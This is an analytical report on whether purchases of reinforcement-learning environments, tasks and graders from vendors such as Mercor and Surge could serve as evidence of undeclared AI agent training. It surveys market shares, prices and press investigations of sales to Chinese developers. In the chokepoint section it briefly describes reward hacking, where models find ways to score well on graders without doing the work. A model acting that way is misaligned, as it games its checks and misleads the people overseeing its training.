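# Purchases of reinforcement-learning environments and agent task data as evidence of undeclared AI agent training

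## What do AI developers buy to train agents, and why might a purchase give them away?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps without a human directing each one. It might find and fix a bug in a program and then test the fix, or prepare a report from a company's files. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train models for this work largely by letting them practise in reinforcement-learning (RL) environments, which are simulated settings such as a code repository or a copy of an office application. Developers build some of these environments themselves and buy many others from outside firms, along with the tasks that models attempt in them.

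Some researchers want governments to steer developers away from general agents and towards tools, which answer questions or perform bounded steps under human direction. A company that secretly trained agents under such a rule would still need training material. If it bought that material, people outside the company would know about the sale. The purchase is therefore a possible clue for a monitor, meaning anyone looking for undeclared training, such as a regulator, treaty body, intelligence service or journalist.

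### How a model learns from a task

A training step begins when a model receives a task, which is an instruction to reach some goal inside an environment. The model runs a command, opens a file or clicks a button, sees the result and acts again. When it stops, a grader scores the attempt. The grader can be a test, a program or a second model that marks the work against a rubric (a list of criteria). Training software then adjusts the first model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it more likely to repeat what earned a high score.

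Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment firms and AI laboratories for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a code repository with a failing test. The environment contains a snapshot of the repository, an operating system, and tools to read and edit files. The task is to fix the bug, and the grader checks the fix by rerunning the tests. Tasks of this kind need checking before anyone trains on them, and *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how the builders of one public collection do it. At least one test must fail before they apply a repair known to be correct. Afterwards, every test that failed must pass, and every test that passed before must still pass.

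A model learns little from one attempt at a task, so GRPO, a common training algorithm, has it try the same task many times and compares the scores. Suppose 2 attempts out of 64 succeed and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is about 0.03, so each success is 0.97 above it and each failure 0.03 below, and the update makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the two successes. If all 64 attempts fail, or all 64 pass, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Buyers therefore care how difficult a task is. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time. As an agent improves, its developer therefore needs harder tasks.

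Environments for office work follow the same pattern. The environment might be a working copy of Excel, and the task might be to turn a raw dataset into a pivot table of revenue by region. The grader compares the result with a reference solution. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often supports only one. Software engineers can build the copy, but someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as a competent answer. According to Kourabi and Patel, finance professionals, doctors and lawyers work as contractors who design tasks, write the expected solutions and specify how to score them.

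Every attempt also leaves a trajectory, the recorded sequence of actions and observations. In supervised training, the developer picks a good trajectory and trains the model to reproduce it. This can work with a single good example, whereas RL needs a reliable grader and attempts that differ in quality. An environment founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories behind the leaders tend to favour supervised training because large-scale RL is hard to run. Since either method can teach a model to act, a monitor who watched only for sales of graded environments would miss a developer who bought trajectories instead. Monitors therefore need to watch for environments, tasks, graders and trajectories, together called agent task data.

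### What a tools-only rule would forbid

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), and argues that the gravest risks come from systems that score high on all three. "Tool AI" is a system that lacks at least one of these properties and that people can control. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but narrow, a small language model is general but weak, and AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but does nothing else. Aguirre would let developers keep building all of these. The proposal relies mainly on limiting computing power, with hard caps of 10^27 operations on the computation that goes into a model and 10^20 operations per second on running it. Those who create systems with all three properties would face strict liability, and developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could claim exemption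 from it.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) focus more directly on agency. They worry about generalist agents, which can plan, act and pursue goals across almost everything people do. As an alternative, they propose a "Scientist AI" that combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which answers questions with probabilities. Its developers would train it to explain events and would not reward it for changing them. The paper contains a research plan and an appeal to policymakers, but no draft prohibition.

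Neither work supplies a ready-made ban on training agents. The simplest ban would forbid autonomous agents that work across many domains and permit tool systems and narrow systems. What a purchase reveals would depend on the ban's exact wording. A company building a Scientist AI has little obvious use for a copy of a spreadsheet program in which a model clicks through menus. It might want recordings of agents at work, though, because Bengio and colleagues also intend their system as a guardrail that checks what agents propose to do. A company building tools in Aguirre's sense could have several lawful uses for the same copy, because his scheme allows narrow autonomous systems and general assistants of limited ability.

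A developer can also easily cross the line late in development. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Much of that change happens in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text, which shapes what the model can do and how it behaves. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built its flagship models from o1 to the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and drew 18 months of improvement from post-training alone. A developer could likewise start with a lawful general model and later turn it into an agent, and an inspector who had checked only the initial training would miss the change.

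### What verification researchers look for instead

Most proposals for policing AI development start with hardware because, as Aguirre explains, software costs almost nothing to copy, crosses borders easily and can be changed instantly, while advanced AI chips are scarce, expensive and made by a few firms. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls chips and data centers the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Even that footprint can be small, and Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide.

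Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that existing methods can mostly detect a site with the power of 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide it. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive exterior. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) is more optimistic about detecting large projects that are split into small pieces. Roughly 235,000 sites in the United States could conceal a cluster of 16 chips, but a covert run would need 130 such clusters, and fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would find at least one of them with 95 percent probability. Inspectors who found the chips would still have to work out what they were computing to tell whether they were being used to train a tool or an agent.

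Agent task data bears on that question, but the verification literature has hardly considered it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways of detecting unauthorized training runs and data centers, and groups them by how much access or hardware control they require. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concentrate on initial training and note that states may need to attend to post-training in future. Koopmanschap and Barten's table of the measures in eight proposals includes satellite surveillance, power monitoring, financial intelligence and the monitoring of researchers' employment, but has no row for purchases of training data. This is partly because their survey covers only agreements that rely on controlling hardware.

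That restriction does not fully explain why these purchases have received little attention, because Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms has no such restriction and still leaves them out. Scher would have intelligence services follow money to detect chip rentals and hiring, and would have inspectors review the training data used on declared chips. RL environments appear once, as an example of valuable data that states might stop from spreading, but Scher does not suggest asking who is buying them. Using these purchases as evidence of undeclared agent training is therefore a little-studied idea, and any judgement of it has to draw on how the market works and on experience with other goods.

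Some existing proposals would also monitor suppliers or business records. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) recommends watching the few manufacturers able to make the pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables, because a finished installation on the seabed would be much harder to find. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, an informal proposal based on anti-money-laundering practice, would combine records of shell companies, server shipments and job advertisements, but not data purchases. The closest proposal comes from trade policy. Dagher (2026) proposes in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American data firms be required to establish who owns a customer and what the data will train before they sell. Dagher's aim is to keep the data from Chinese laboratories, but the records would also be useful for monitoring agent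 training.

### How to weigh a signal

A detection signal is any observation that is more likely if the forbidden activity is going on than if it is not. Two numbers describe it. The hit rate is the probability that the monitor sees the signal when a developer is training agents in secret. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the monitor sees it when the developer is doing nothing forbidden. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which tells the monitor how far to revise an earlier opinion:

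posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If a monitor puts the odds of undeclared training at 1 to 20 and then sees a signal that is five times as likely at a guilty firm as at an innocent one (a likelihood ratio of 5), the odds become 5 to 20. The probability rises from about 5 percent to 20 percent, which might justify an inspection but hardly a penalty. A signal found at nine out of ten guilty firms doesn't change the odds if it is also found at nine out of ten innocent ones, because the ratio is then 1.

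Finding no purchases also has a likelihood ratio, which is one minus the hit rate, divided by one minus the false-alarm rate. When developers hiding agent training can easily avoid buying from outsiders, the hit rate is low and this ratio is close to 1, so a monitor learns little from finding no purchases. The monitor also cannot simply multiply the ratios of several clues, because the clues may overlap. For example, an invoice and a line in a client list may both record the same sale, in which case the second adds little to the first.

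Sellers may be unable to tell a lawful purchase of agent task data from one made for undeclared training. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much customers used the firm's environments for RL and how much for producing model trajectories. Some customers want environments only to test a finished system. Arms control negotiators faced a similar problem, according to an essay in War on the Rocks. Seismology could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, and the negotiators could not agree on how many inspections should settle the doubtful cases. The 1963 test-ban treaty did not cover underground tests.

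### Where a purchase could show

A monitor could look first at contracts and payments. Barber and Denain report that deals often run to six or seven figures a quarter, which is enough to leave invoices and bank transfers. The specification attached to a contract could be more useful than the sum, because it describes a skill that the buyer wants a model to have, such as working across a chat program, a browser and a code editor, whereas an electricity bill shows only that computers are running. Dagher describes laboratories that run experiments, find out what the model still cannot do and return for data to fill the gap, so a series of orders would give a rough record of a model's progress.

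Vendors' client lists may also give developers away. Kourabi and Patel report that almost all the environment start-ups they name have between one and three customers. They also report that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train and develop ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its users. Developers already act as though suppliers could give them away. After Meta took over most of the data firm Scale AI, several rival laboratories largely stopped using it, which Kourabi and Patel say was to keep Meta from seeing which data they wanted most. Barber and Denain list confidentiality about training priorities among the reasons for building environments in-house.

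Contractors who write tasks know what the model has to do in them, whether or not they know which developer will receive the tasks. Dagher counts tens of thousands of contractors at each of the leading firms and sees potential whistleblowers among them. Verification researchers already use human sources for other purposes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies chiefly on intelligence from its member states and treats whistleblowers as a further source, because people inside a secret project may themselves fear what the project is making. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that national intelligence services, unlike invited inspectors, may get results without the suspect's cooperation. Both are concerned with insiders and state secrets, but a lawyer paid by the hour to write practice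 tasks is not an insider, usually knows no secrets, and may not realize that the work would interest a monitor.

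## Who sells agent training data, who buys it, and how few firms would a monitor have to watch?

To use contracts, client lists or contractors' accounts as evidence, a monitor must first know which firms hold them. The vendors, meaning the firms that sell agent task data or the expert labour behind it, are mostly a handful of large firms that recruit professionals by the thousand and several dozen small ones that build environments. If almost every developer had to buy from the large firms, they would form a chokepoint, a place in the supply chain that buyers cannot easily avoid, as the few makers of advanced AI chips do. The available figures suggest that the large firms take most of the money, but that does not mean a developer with something to hide would have to deal with them.

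### Labour firms and environment builders

The large vendors include Surge, Mercor, Turing, Handshake and Scale AI. These vendors used to sell mainly hand-labelled data and now sell environments too. Several began as job-matching or interviewing companies and, according to Kourabi and Patel, found that connecting AI developers with experts was worth more. A founder told Barber and Denain that the main attraction of such firms is that "they have the guys", so they can staff a project faster than a developer could hire. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports in its profile *Mercor* that the firm has about 400 full-time staff and more than 30,000 contractors active each week, with over 5,000 on some single projects.

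The environment builders are much smaller. At the start of 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 of them, and almost all had fewer than 20 employees and had raised only their first outside funding. Some hire programmers overseas to copy the screens of websites such as the food-delivery service DoorDash. Mechanize focuses on software-engineering tasks, and HUD sells tools that turn an existing program into an environment. Most builders supply their products under exclusive contracts and don't make them public, but Prime Intellect publishes its environments and runs a hub where others can share theirs.

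The two kinds of vendor overlap. In July 2026 Mercor, a large firm whose experts write tasks and graders, bought Deeptune, a New York start-up that had spent two years copying hundreds of business applications for models to attempt such tasks in. Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, reports that Deeptune was already supplying leading AI developers and that Mercor was a customer. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had personally invested in Deeptune less than four months earlier, largely with a purchase in mind. A monitor with access to Mercor's records could now see both the tasks and the environments in an order, whereas each firm might have held records of only one before the deal.

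Ordinary software companies can also supply environments, because they know their own products well. Barber and Denain point to Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify and Stripe. They think such partners probably help create environments or tasks, though the terms are not public. A monitor who relied on a list of data vendors would miss these companies, and the agreements might look like ordinary product partnerships.

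### What the data costs

Most public knowledge of prices comes from Barber and Denain's January 2026 interview study. They spoke with nine people on calls and got written answers from nine more, while another four only checked the findings. They quote their sources anonymously and do not say how many worked for vendors and how many for developers. The sources described prices from experience, and sellers among them may have had reason to quote high. Their figures are good enough to tell thousands of dollars from millions, but not to estimate an average.

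Several interviewees agreed that a task costs $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. A researcher at a newer laboratory had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, while a founder said that seven figures a quarter or more was common. Copied websites cost about $20,000 each. Barber and Denain take this figure from Kourabi and Patel, so the two sources do not independently confirm it. A faithful copy of a complicated product, such as the workplace chat program Slack, can cost around $300,000.

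Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost roughly four to five times as much as off-the-shelf data, which vendors sell to several buyers. This ratio helps explain why small builders have so few customers. A firm that sells an environment without exclusivity needs four or five buyers to earn what one exclusive buyer would pay, and only a few developers spend on this scale. When five developers buy the same environment, the purchase reveals little about any of them. An exclusive commission reveals more, but fewer people know about it, perhaps only the vendor and the buyer.

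Developers buy a copy of a website once and reuse it for later models, according to Kourabi and Patel. A developer who stocked up before a ban took effect might need no new environments for some time. Tasks need replacing sooner because they become too easy as the model improves, so repeat orders for harder tasks would be a better sign of continuing training than the purchase of another copied website.

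All of this costs little compared with computing. The technology news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, according to Barber and Denain, though actual spending may have differed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026, based on the company's filing for a stock-market listing. Half a year of environment purchases at the discussed rate would come to about $500 million, or less than 6 percent of that expense. A developer's accounts can include a sum of this size in a broader cost line without listing it separately, so a monitor would learn more from the vendor's invoices than from the developer's published totals.

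The cost of computing pushes developers towards vendors that check their work well, even when tasks are cheap. Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a $200 task that teaches nothing wastes twelve times its price in computing.

### How the main developers buy

The leading developers buy in such different ways that no single purchasing pattern would fit them all. Only Kourabi and Patel describe this buying in detail, and they present much of their account as belief.

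Anthropic buys from many environment firms. It is often a new firm's first customer, offers exclusive contracts and sometimes advises on how to build the environments. Kourabi and Patel think it works with more than a dozen such firms and wants a crowded market, in which competition lowers prices and investors bear part of the cost. They believe that, to manage so many suppliers, Anthropic has built a vendor platform and requires most environments to follow particular technical frameworks. If a developer's required format is distinctive, a monitor may be able to use it to identify the developer behind an environment, even when the contract names somebody else.

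OpenAI appears to use fewer vendors but spend more on data in total, because it trains models for several purposes at once. It is also building its own human data team, and contractors' work passes through its internal platform, Feather. Elon Musk's xAI has hired "AI tutors" directly since its launch. At Google DeepMind, researchers in separate teams arrange their own purchases, mostly for coding and computer use. Google owns Docs, Sheets, Drive and Maps, so it does not need to pay anyone to imitate them.

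These buying habits affect what a monitor should conclude from finding no purchases. If Anthropic stopped buying environments, dozens of suppliers would probably notice, so the absence of purchases would be informative. Google could train agents on its own office software, which would leave much less evidence outside the company. Other developers could also build environments in-house, at a cost.

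The list of buyers is also growing. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with two younger developers, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, November 2026) says that large technology companies, makers of open models and Fortune 500 firms were adopting the same services. Foody expects ordinary businesses to start from a capable open model and train it further on their own work, with far fewer resources than the leading developers need. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, an investor in Mercor, also expects demand to spread beyond the leading developers. Both Foody and Das have an interest in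 that forecast. If it comes true, banks and insurers will place orders that today would suggest an AI laboratory, and a secret developer could pass for a bank or insurer.

### Scale AI after Meta's investment

Scale AI, one of the largest vendors of 2024, shows how quickly customers can leave. Kourabi and Patel put its revenue that year above $1.4 billion and report that all the leading developers spent considerable sums with it. In 2025 Meta, which trains its own models, invested in the company and absorbed most of it, and some of Scale's staff moved to Meta's new Superintelligence group. By January 2026 several laboratories had mostly stopped giving Scale work. It kept some data contracts and still produced evaluations, but other vendors had taken over much of its former business.

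Kourabi and Patel's explanation that customers wanted to hide their data needs from Meta is plausible, but they don't quote a customer saying so, and other causes may have contributed. Business was already moving to Surge and others before the deal. In January 2025, Palazzolo's *A Competitor of Scale AI Doubles Its Revenue, Thanks to Reasoning* described a rival's rapid growth. Customers may also have doubted that Scale would serve them as well after its leaders left for Meta.

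Mercor had a milder version of this problem in 2026, when hackers broke into its systems. Meta paused all work with the firm while it investigated, according to Sacra. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) treats Meta's business as lost. The customer was again reacting to the risk that a vendor would expose its data, this time to hackers rather than a competitor.

If Kourabi and Patel are right about the motive, a vendor's order book is worth reading. But the same events are also evidence against treating vendors as a chokepoint. Several of the world's largest buyers dropped one of their largest suppliers, and their agents kept improving. Developers who left Scale to keep secrets from Meta could leave any vendor they knew was reporting to a regulator. Avoiding the regulator this way would be harder if every vendor had to report.

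Shared ownership does not always create the same danger. Nvidia's stake in Mercor, for example, is too small to give it a position like Meta's at Scale. The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor* reports that Nvidia uses Mercor's services to develop its own open models, and Nvidia invested in the firm in November 2026. The whole funding round raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, which is less than 4 percent of the company, and Nvidia was one of 13 investors that Foody named.

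### Which market shares are known

Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of this market. The best figures come from Mercor's financial documents, which The Information saw. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent of that, or roughly $560 million, came from developers of foundation models, the general models that other AI products are built on.

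These are gross figures, which count everything customers pay. Contractors receive 60 to 70 percent of that, according to Sacra, so Mercor kept perhaps $185 million to $245 million of the $614 million. The gross figure is more useful to a monitor than what Mercor keeps, because it measures how much developers are buying. Some of the other figures are annualized, meaning they are a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

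| Vendor | Revenue | Period | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | above $1.4 billion | 2024 | an estimate in Kourabi and Patel |
| Surge | about $1 billion, annualized | start of 2026 | a belief of Kourabi and Patel |
| Mercor | $760 million, annualized | end of 2025 | Sacra |
| Mercor | $614 million, gross | first half of 2026 | documents seen by The Information |
| Mercor | above $2 billion, annualized | June 2026 | Foody's statement, reported by Riley |
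| Mercor | $3 billion, annualized and gross | end of October 2026 | an estimate by Sacra |

The Mercor figures are reasonably consistent. The firm brought in an average of about $102 million a month in the first half, and a $2 billion annual pace in June means about $167 million that month, as expected of a firm growing this fast. No comparable document supports the October estimate.

There is no total for the small builders' revenue, but the reported numbers allow a rough guess. If 35 firms each had one to three customers, and each customer paid $300,000 to $1 million a quarter, the firms together would have earned $42 million to $420 million a year. Surge and Mercor together took in about $1.8 billion a year at the time, if the estimates are right. On these assumptions, the two large firms had at least four times the revenue of all the small builders combined.

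The guess could be wrong in either direction. Some contracts exceed $1 million a quarter, and there were more than 35 builders. The large firms' revenue also covers all kinds of expert data, including ratings of chatbot answers, and no published figure separates out the part used to train agents. The $1 billion budget that Anthropic discussed is more than twice the upper end of the estimate for the builders, so either much of that money was meant for the large firms, or Anthropic was planning contracts far bigger than those the interviewees described. It is fairly safe to say that a few vendors dominate expert data as a whole, but their share of agent task data is unknown.

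### Is the market a chokepoint?

The best reason to think that watching the large vendors would catch undeclared training is that good tasks are hard to produce in quantity. Almost anyone can copy a website, but a laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that most people use AI to make buggy copies that are useless for training. Graders need many rounds of correction before models stop finding ways to score well without doing the work, a fault known as reward hacking. One founder said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking what they write is hard. The ban under discussion concerns agents that work across many fields, so a developer training one would want tasks from accountants, lawyers, doctors and engineers at the same time, and few firms can organize that.

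A smaller programme could manage without Surge or Mercor. Kourabi and Patel report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model using 24,667 coding tasks extracted from the code-sharing site GitHub. At $200 to $2,000 each, that many tasks would cost between $5 million and $49 million. At $1,000 each, they would cost about $25 million, which a developer could divide among six small builders, paying each about $1 million a quarter for a year. None of those contracts would be unusual or appear in either firm's books.

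For this reason, a vendor's market share is a poor guide to the chance of catching a secret developer. Suppose that the large firms take 90 percent of all spending on agent task data and that a monitor can read every one of their contracts. If each secret developer bought from a single vendor, chosen in proportion to its sales, the monitor would see 90 percent of them. If half of them deliberately avoided the large firms, the share would fall to 45 percent, and if all of them did, to zero. Market share reflects the choices of buyers who have no reason to hide, so it is weak evidence of where secret developers would buy. The comparison with chips fails here because a developer who avoids the main chipmakers gets much worse chips or none, while one who avoids the main data vendors may just get tasks that are narrower or need more checking.

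The list of large vendors also goes out of date quickly. Three college students founded Mercor in January 2023. Sacra estimates that its annualized revenue was $1 million at the end of 2023 and about $35 million a year later. A monitor who ranked vendors by revenue at the end of 2024 would have put Scale near the top of the watch list and might have left Mercor off. Less than two years later, Mercor's reported revenue was higher than Scale's had ever been in these estimates, and Scale had lost much of its business with the leading developers.

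A monitor would have few firms to watch, though. The known specialist market in the United States and Europe consists of about five large firms and some 40 builders, and Barber has compiled a public list of the start-ups. A regulator could write to all of them in a week, and bank and food-safety regulators supervise many more. But such a list leaves out software companies that build environments around their own products, programmers abroad who can copy a website for anyone, and vendors in China, where investors are trying to set up local rivals to the Western firms. Kourabi and Patel also believe that some buyers acquire failed start-ups just for their private code, which they can turn into coding tasks. To a lawyer handling such a sale, it would look like the takeover of a bankrupt company rather than a purchase of training data.

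Vendors would have their own reasons not to help a monitor. A builder with two customers of equal size loses half its revenue if one leaves, and large firms are exposed too. *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear* (Hornstein) describes Mercor's reliance on a few model developers as a risk to its business. Few such firms would volunteer a suspicion about a client, so a monitor would need either the legal power to demand their records or a way to learn about the sales without their cooperation.

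## What have outsiders already learned from contracts, client lists and sales talks?

In 2026, journalists and analysts reported that American vendors were selling training data to Chinese AI developers. The journalists and analysts had no power to demand records, and the vendors told them almost nothing. Their reporting is the closest thing so far to a real-world test of what outsiders can learn about such purchases when buyers and sellers take only ordinary commercial precautions. It was not a case of undeclared agent training, because the sales were legal and the buyers were building agents openly.

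### A belief about Surge

In January, Kourabi and Patel wrote for the research firm SemiAnalysis that they thought Surge was selling to Chinese developers such as Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, which makes GLM. They also believed that access to RL environments had "played a huge part" in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They cited no contract or source for either belief.

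They may have reasoned partly from what the models could do. They write that when a company advertises a model that is better at making slide decks or spreadsheets, the improvement comes directly from additional RL. A monitor could therefore learn something about a developer's training from its product announcements. But an announcement would not show who had supplied the environments, and a developer that wanted to hide its training would not make one.

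The claim sounded more certain when others repeated it. In September, Dagher introduced it as long-standing speculation among experts, but then wrote that SemiAnalysis had said Surge sells environments to the two developers, omitting SemiAnalysis's "we think". A monitor who treated Dagher's article as a second report of the sales would count SemiAnalysis's belief twice.

### What Forbes reported in August

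Forbes revealed much more on 5 August in an investigation by Anna Tong. *The $500M Side Door*, an issue of the technology newsletter Roko's Basilisk, summarizes it. Sales staff from the largest American data firms went to a machine-learning conference in Seoul expecting to meet their usual American customers. They found Chinese developers waiting with lists of data they wanted, and Tencent's list included cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. Such a list is good evidence of what a buyer wants to train, but it does not show that anyone agreed to supply the data.

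According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, Forbes also described communications suggesting purchase arrangements between Mercor and an employee of Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Forbes did not identify what Alibaba bought. Mercor sells evaluations of finished models as well as training data, so the messages alone could not show that Alibaba was buying material to train agents.

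According to the investigation, Mercor got about 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers, and AfterQuery, another American data firm, had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Neither company confirmed its figure. Both figures cover a vendor's sales to China as a whole, so they don't show how much any one developer bought or whether it bought environments.

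The vendors' travel and hiring offered other clues. Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, had travelled to China to meet executives at AI developers, and Mercor had hired a manager to look after customers in the region. Chen's trip could mean that Surge was already selling to these developers or only that it was trying to. Mercor's hire is somewhat better evidence of business, because a company seldom pays someone to manage customers it doesn't have or soon expect.

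Mercor declined to comment, while AfterQuery and Surge said they do not disclose customers. Roko's Basilisk stresses that none of them denied doing business with Chinese developers. The lack of a denial means little, because a vendor that never names customers would give the same answer whether or not any were Chinese. By the end of the month, reporters had linked a fourth vendor, Turing, to Chinese developers. None of the four companies replied when King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, reported a congressman's demand that vendors stop such work if they wanted government contracts.

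The vendors' own client lists were less useful. Surge has listed the US Army and Air Force among its customers. Mercor's fundraising documents named the financial companies Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. Companies choose such names to impress investors and other customers. They have no obvious reason to include a foreign developer that supplies little revenue and might embarrass them, or a developer that is training agents in secret.

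### Tracing the $500 million

Forbes's best-known figure is that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, an average of about $83 million each. Two data-labelling entrepreneurs told Forbes they got this figure from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure is therefore second-hand, and it was an estimate to begin with, because an executive at Tencent has to guess at the other five developers' budgets. Buyers may also have reason to describe the market as large, since that could attract more vendors to compete for their orders.

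EconoTimes points out that the $500 million figure covers data labelling in general and that Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments. The share spent on agent task data could be most of the total or a small fraction of it.

King, EconoTimes and Dagher repeat the estimate but add no evidence for it, since all of them depend on the same two entrepreneurs. King and EconoTimes both cite Forbes, and Dagher raises the figure slightly, to "over $500 million".

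The vendors' reported revenue offers a rough check. Mercor's annualized revenue was about $2 billion in June, and 2 percent of that is $40 million. Adding AfterQuery's $50 million gives $90 million, or 18 percent of the estimated total.

Mercor's share of this is probably too high, because the 2 percent refers to the whole second quarter and the $2 billion rate to June alone. Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year was $614 million. If second-quarter revenue was no lower than first-quarter revenue, it was at least $307 million. If first-quarter revenue at least matched the late-2025 rate of $760 million a year, it was at least $190 million, which leaves at most $424 million for the second quarter. Two percent of second-quarter revenue is then between $6 million and $8.5 million, or about $25 million to $34 million a year. Adding AfterQuery's $50 million brings the traceable amount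 to between $75 million and $84 million, which is 15 to 17 percent of the estimate. The real amount could be higher, because AfterQuery's figure is a minimum, or lower, because some of its Chinese customers may not be among the six largest developers.

More than $400 million is therefore unaccounted for. If all of it had gone to Surge, it would have been about two-fifths of the $1 billion annual revenue that Kourabi and Patel attributed to the company at the start of 2026. That would be surprising, because they also say that firms of this kind earn most of their revenue from Western developers. Either several other vendors each sold tens of millions of dollars of data to China, or the estimate is too high, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

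A vendor's size is a poor guide to how much it sells to China. AfterQuery seems to have earned more from China than Mercor did, although Mercor is one of the largest vendors in the market. A monitor who watched only Mercor, Surge, Turing, Handshake and Scale AI would have missed AfterQuery and at least $50 million in sales.

### ChinaTalk's nine vendors

On 26 October, *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026) covered another report, which warned that the sales threatened national security and American leadership in technology. ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, published the next detailed findings on 11 November. It named nine companies in connection with work for Chinese developers: Mercor, Surge, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible.

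According to EconoTimes, ChinaTalk said that the type of work and the evidence for it varied by company. The list is best read as nine firms that did some kind of work connected with Chinese developers, because the investigation did not establish that all nine sold RL environments. A monitor would have to judge each company separately.

The most specific finding came from ChinaTalk, which said data it had reviewed indicated that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. This is better evidence than the belief about Surge because it rests on records and identifies the buyer, the seller and the type of product. Forbes had earlier evidence linking Mercor and Alibaba, but it didn't identify a product. In September, Mercor published a guide to training a Qwen model, but the guide doesn't mention a sale to Alibaba.

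Other evidence about Alibaba makes the purchase more plausible. Kourabi and Patel reported in January that most Chinese developers were only beginning to scale up RL and that post-training for Alibaba's Qwen used about 5 percent as much computing power as its initial training. A developer in that position would need many more tasks to catch up. But this evidence doesn't show how many environments Alibaba bought or what it did with them.

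ChinaTalk warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have both civilian and harmful uses, but its investigation did not establish that the reported sales covered those fields. It added that coding work alone does not necessarily make a model good at hacking. Forbes had reported Tencent's interest in cybersecurity data, which is evidence of demand but does not establish that the reported sales included such data.

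ChinaTalk's November list included all four companies that reporters had named by the end of August. This overlap is weak evidence that few vendors remain to be found, because ChinaTalk could start from the names already in the press, so the two lists may not be independent. The list also omitted at least one supplier, Appen, although Palazzolo had already described its work for such customers in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*. Appen is Australian, so a total for American vendors would not include its sales either.

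Resale makes the evidence harder to interpret. ChinaTalk says that vendors may adapt or reuse environments, and Forbes describes standardized datasets that a vendor can offer to several buyers. Roko's Basilisk explains that vendors develop methods for writing tasks and scoring rules on custom projects for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, then use those methods to make a standard package. Vendors earn their best profit margins by selling that package repeatedly. A Chinese developer that buys one can save months of trial and error, but an order for off-the-shelf data reveals little about the developer's own plans.

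### An Asian office and a quarrel between founders

Mercor remained interested in the region despite the publicity. In late November, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cited two people with knowledge of the company's plan to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win business from Chinese developers. A planned office is weaker evidence than a contract, since a company can open one and fail to find customers. But outsiders can check it more easily, because the company will have to rent premises and advertise for staff.

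In early December, the founders of two rival companies, Micro1 and Scale AI, publicly criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, according to the Russian business news site RB.ru. Mercor's chief executive, Foody, rejected the accusation that the company was helping those clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

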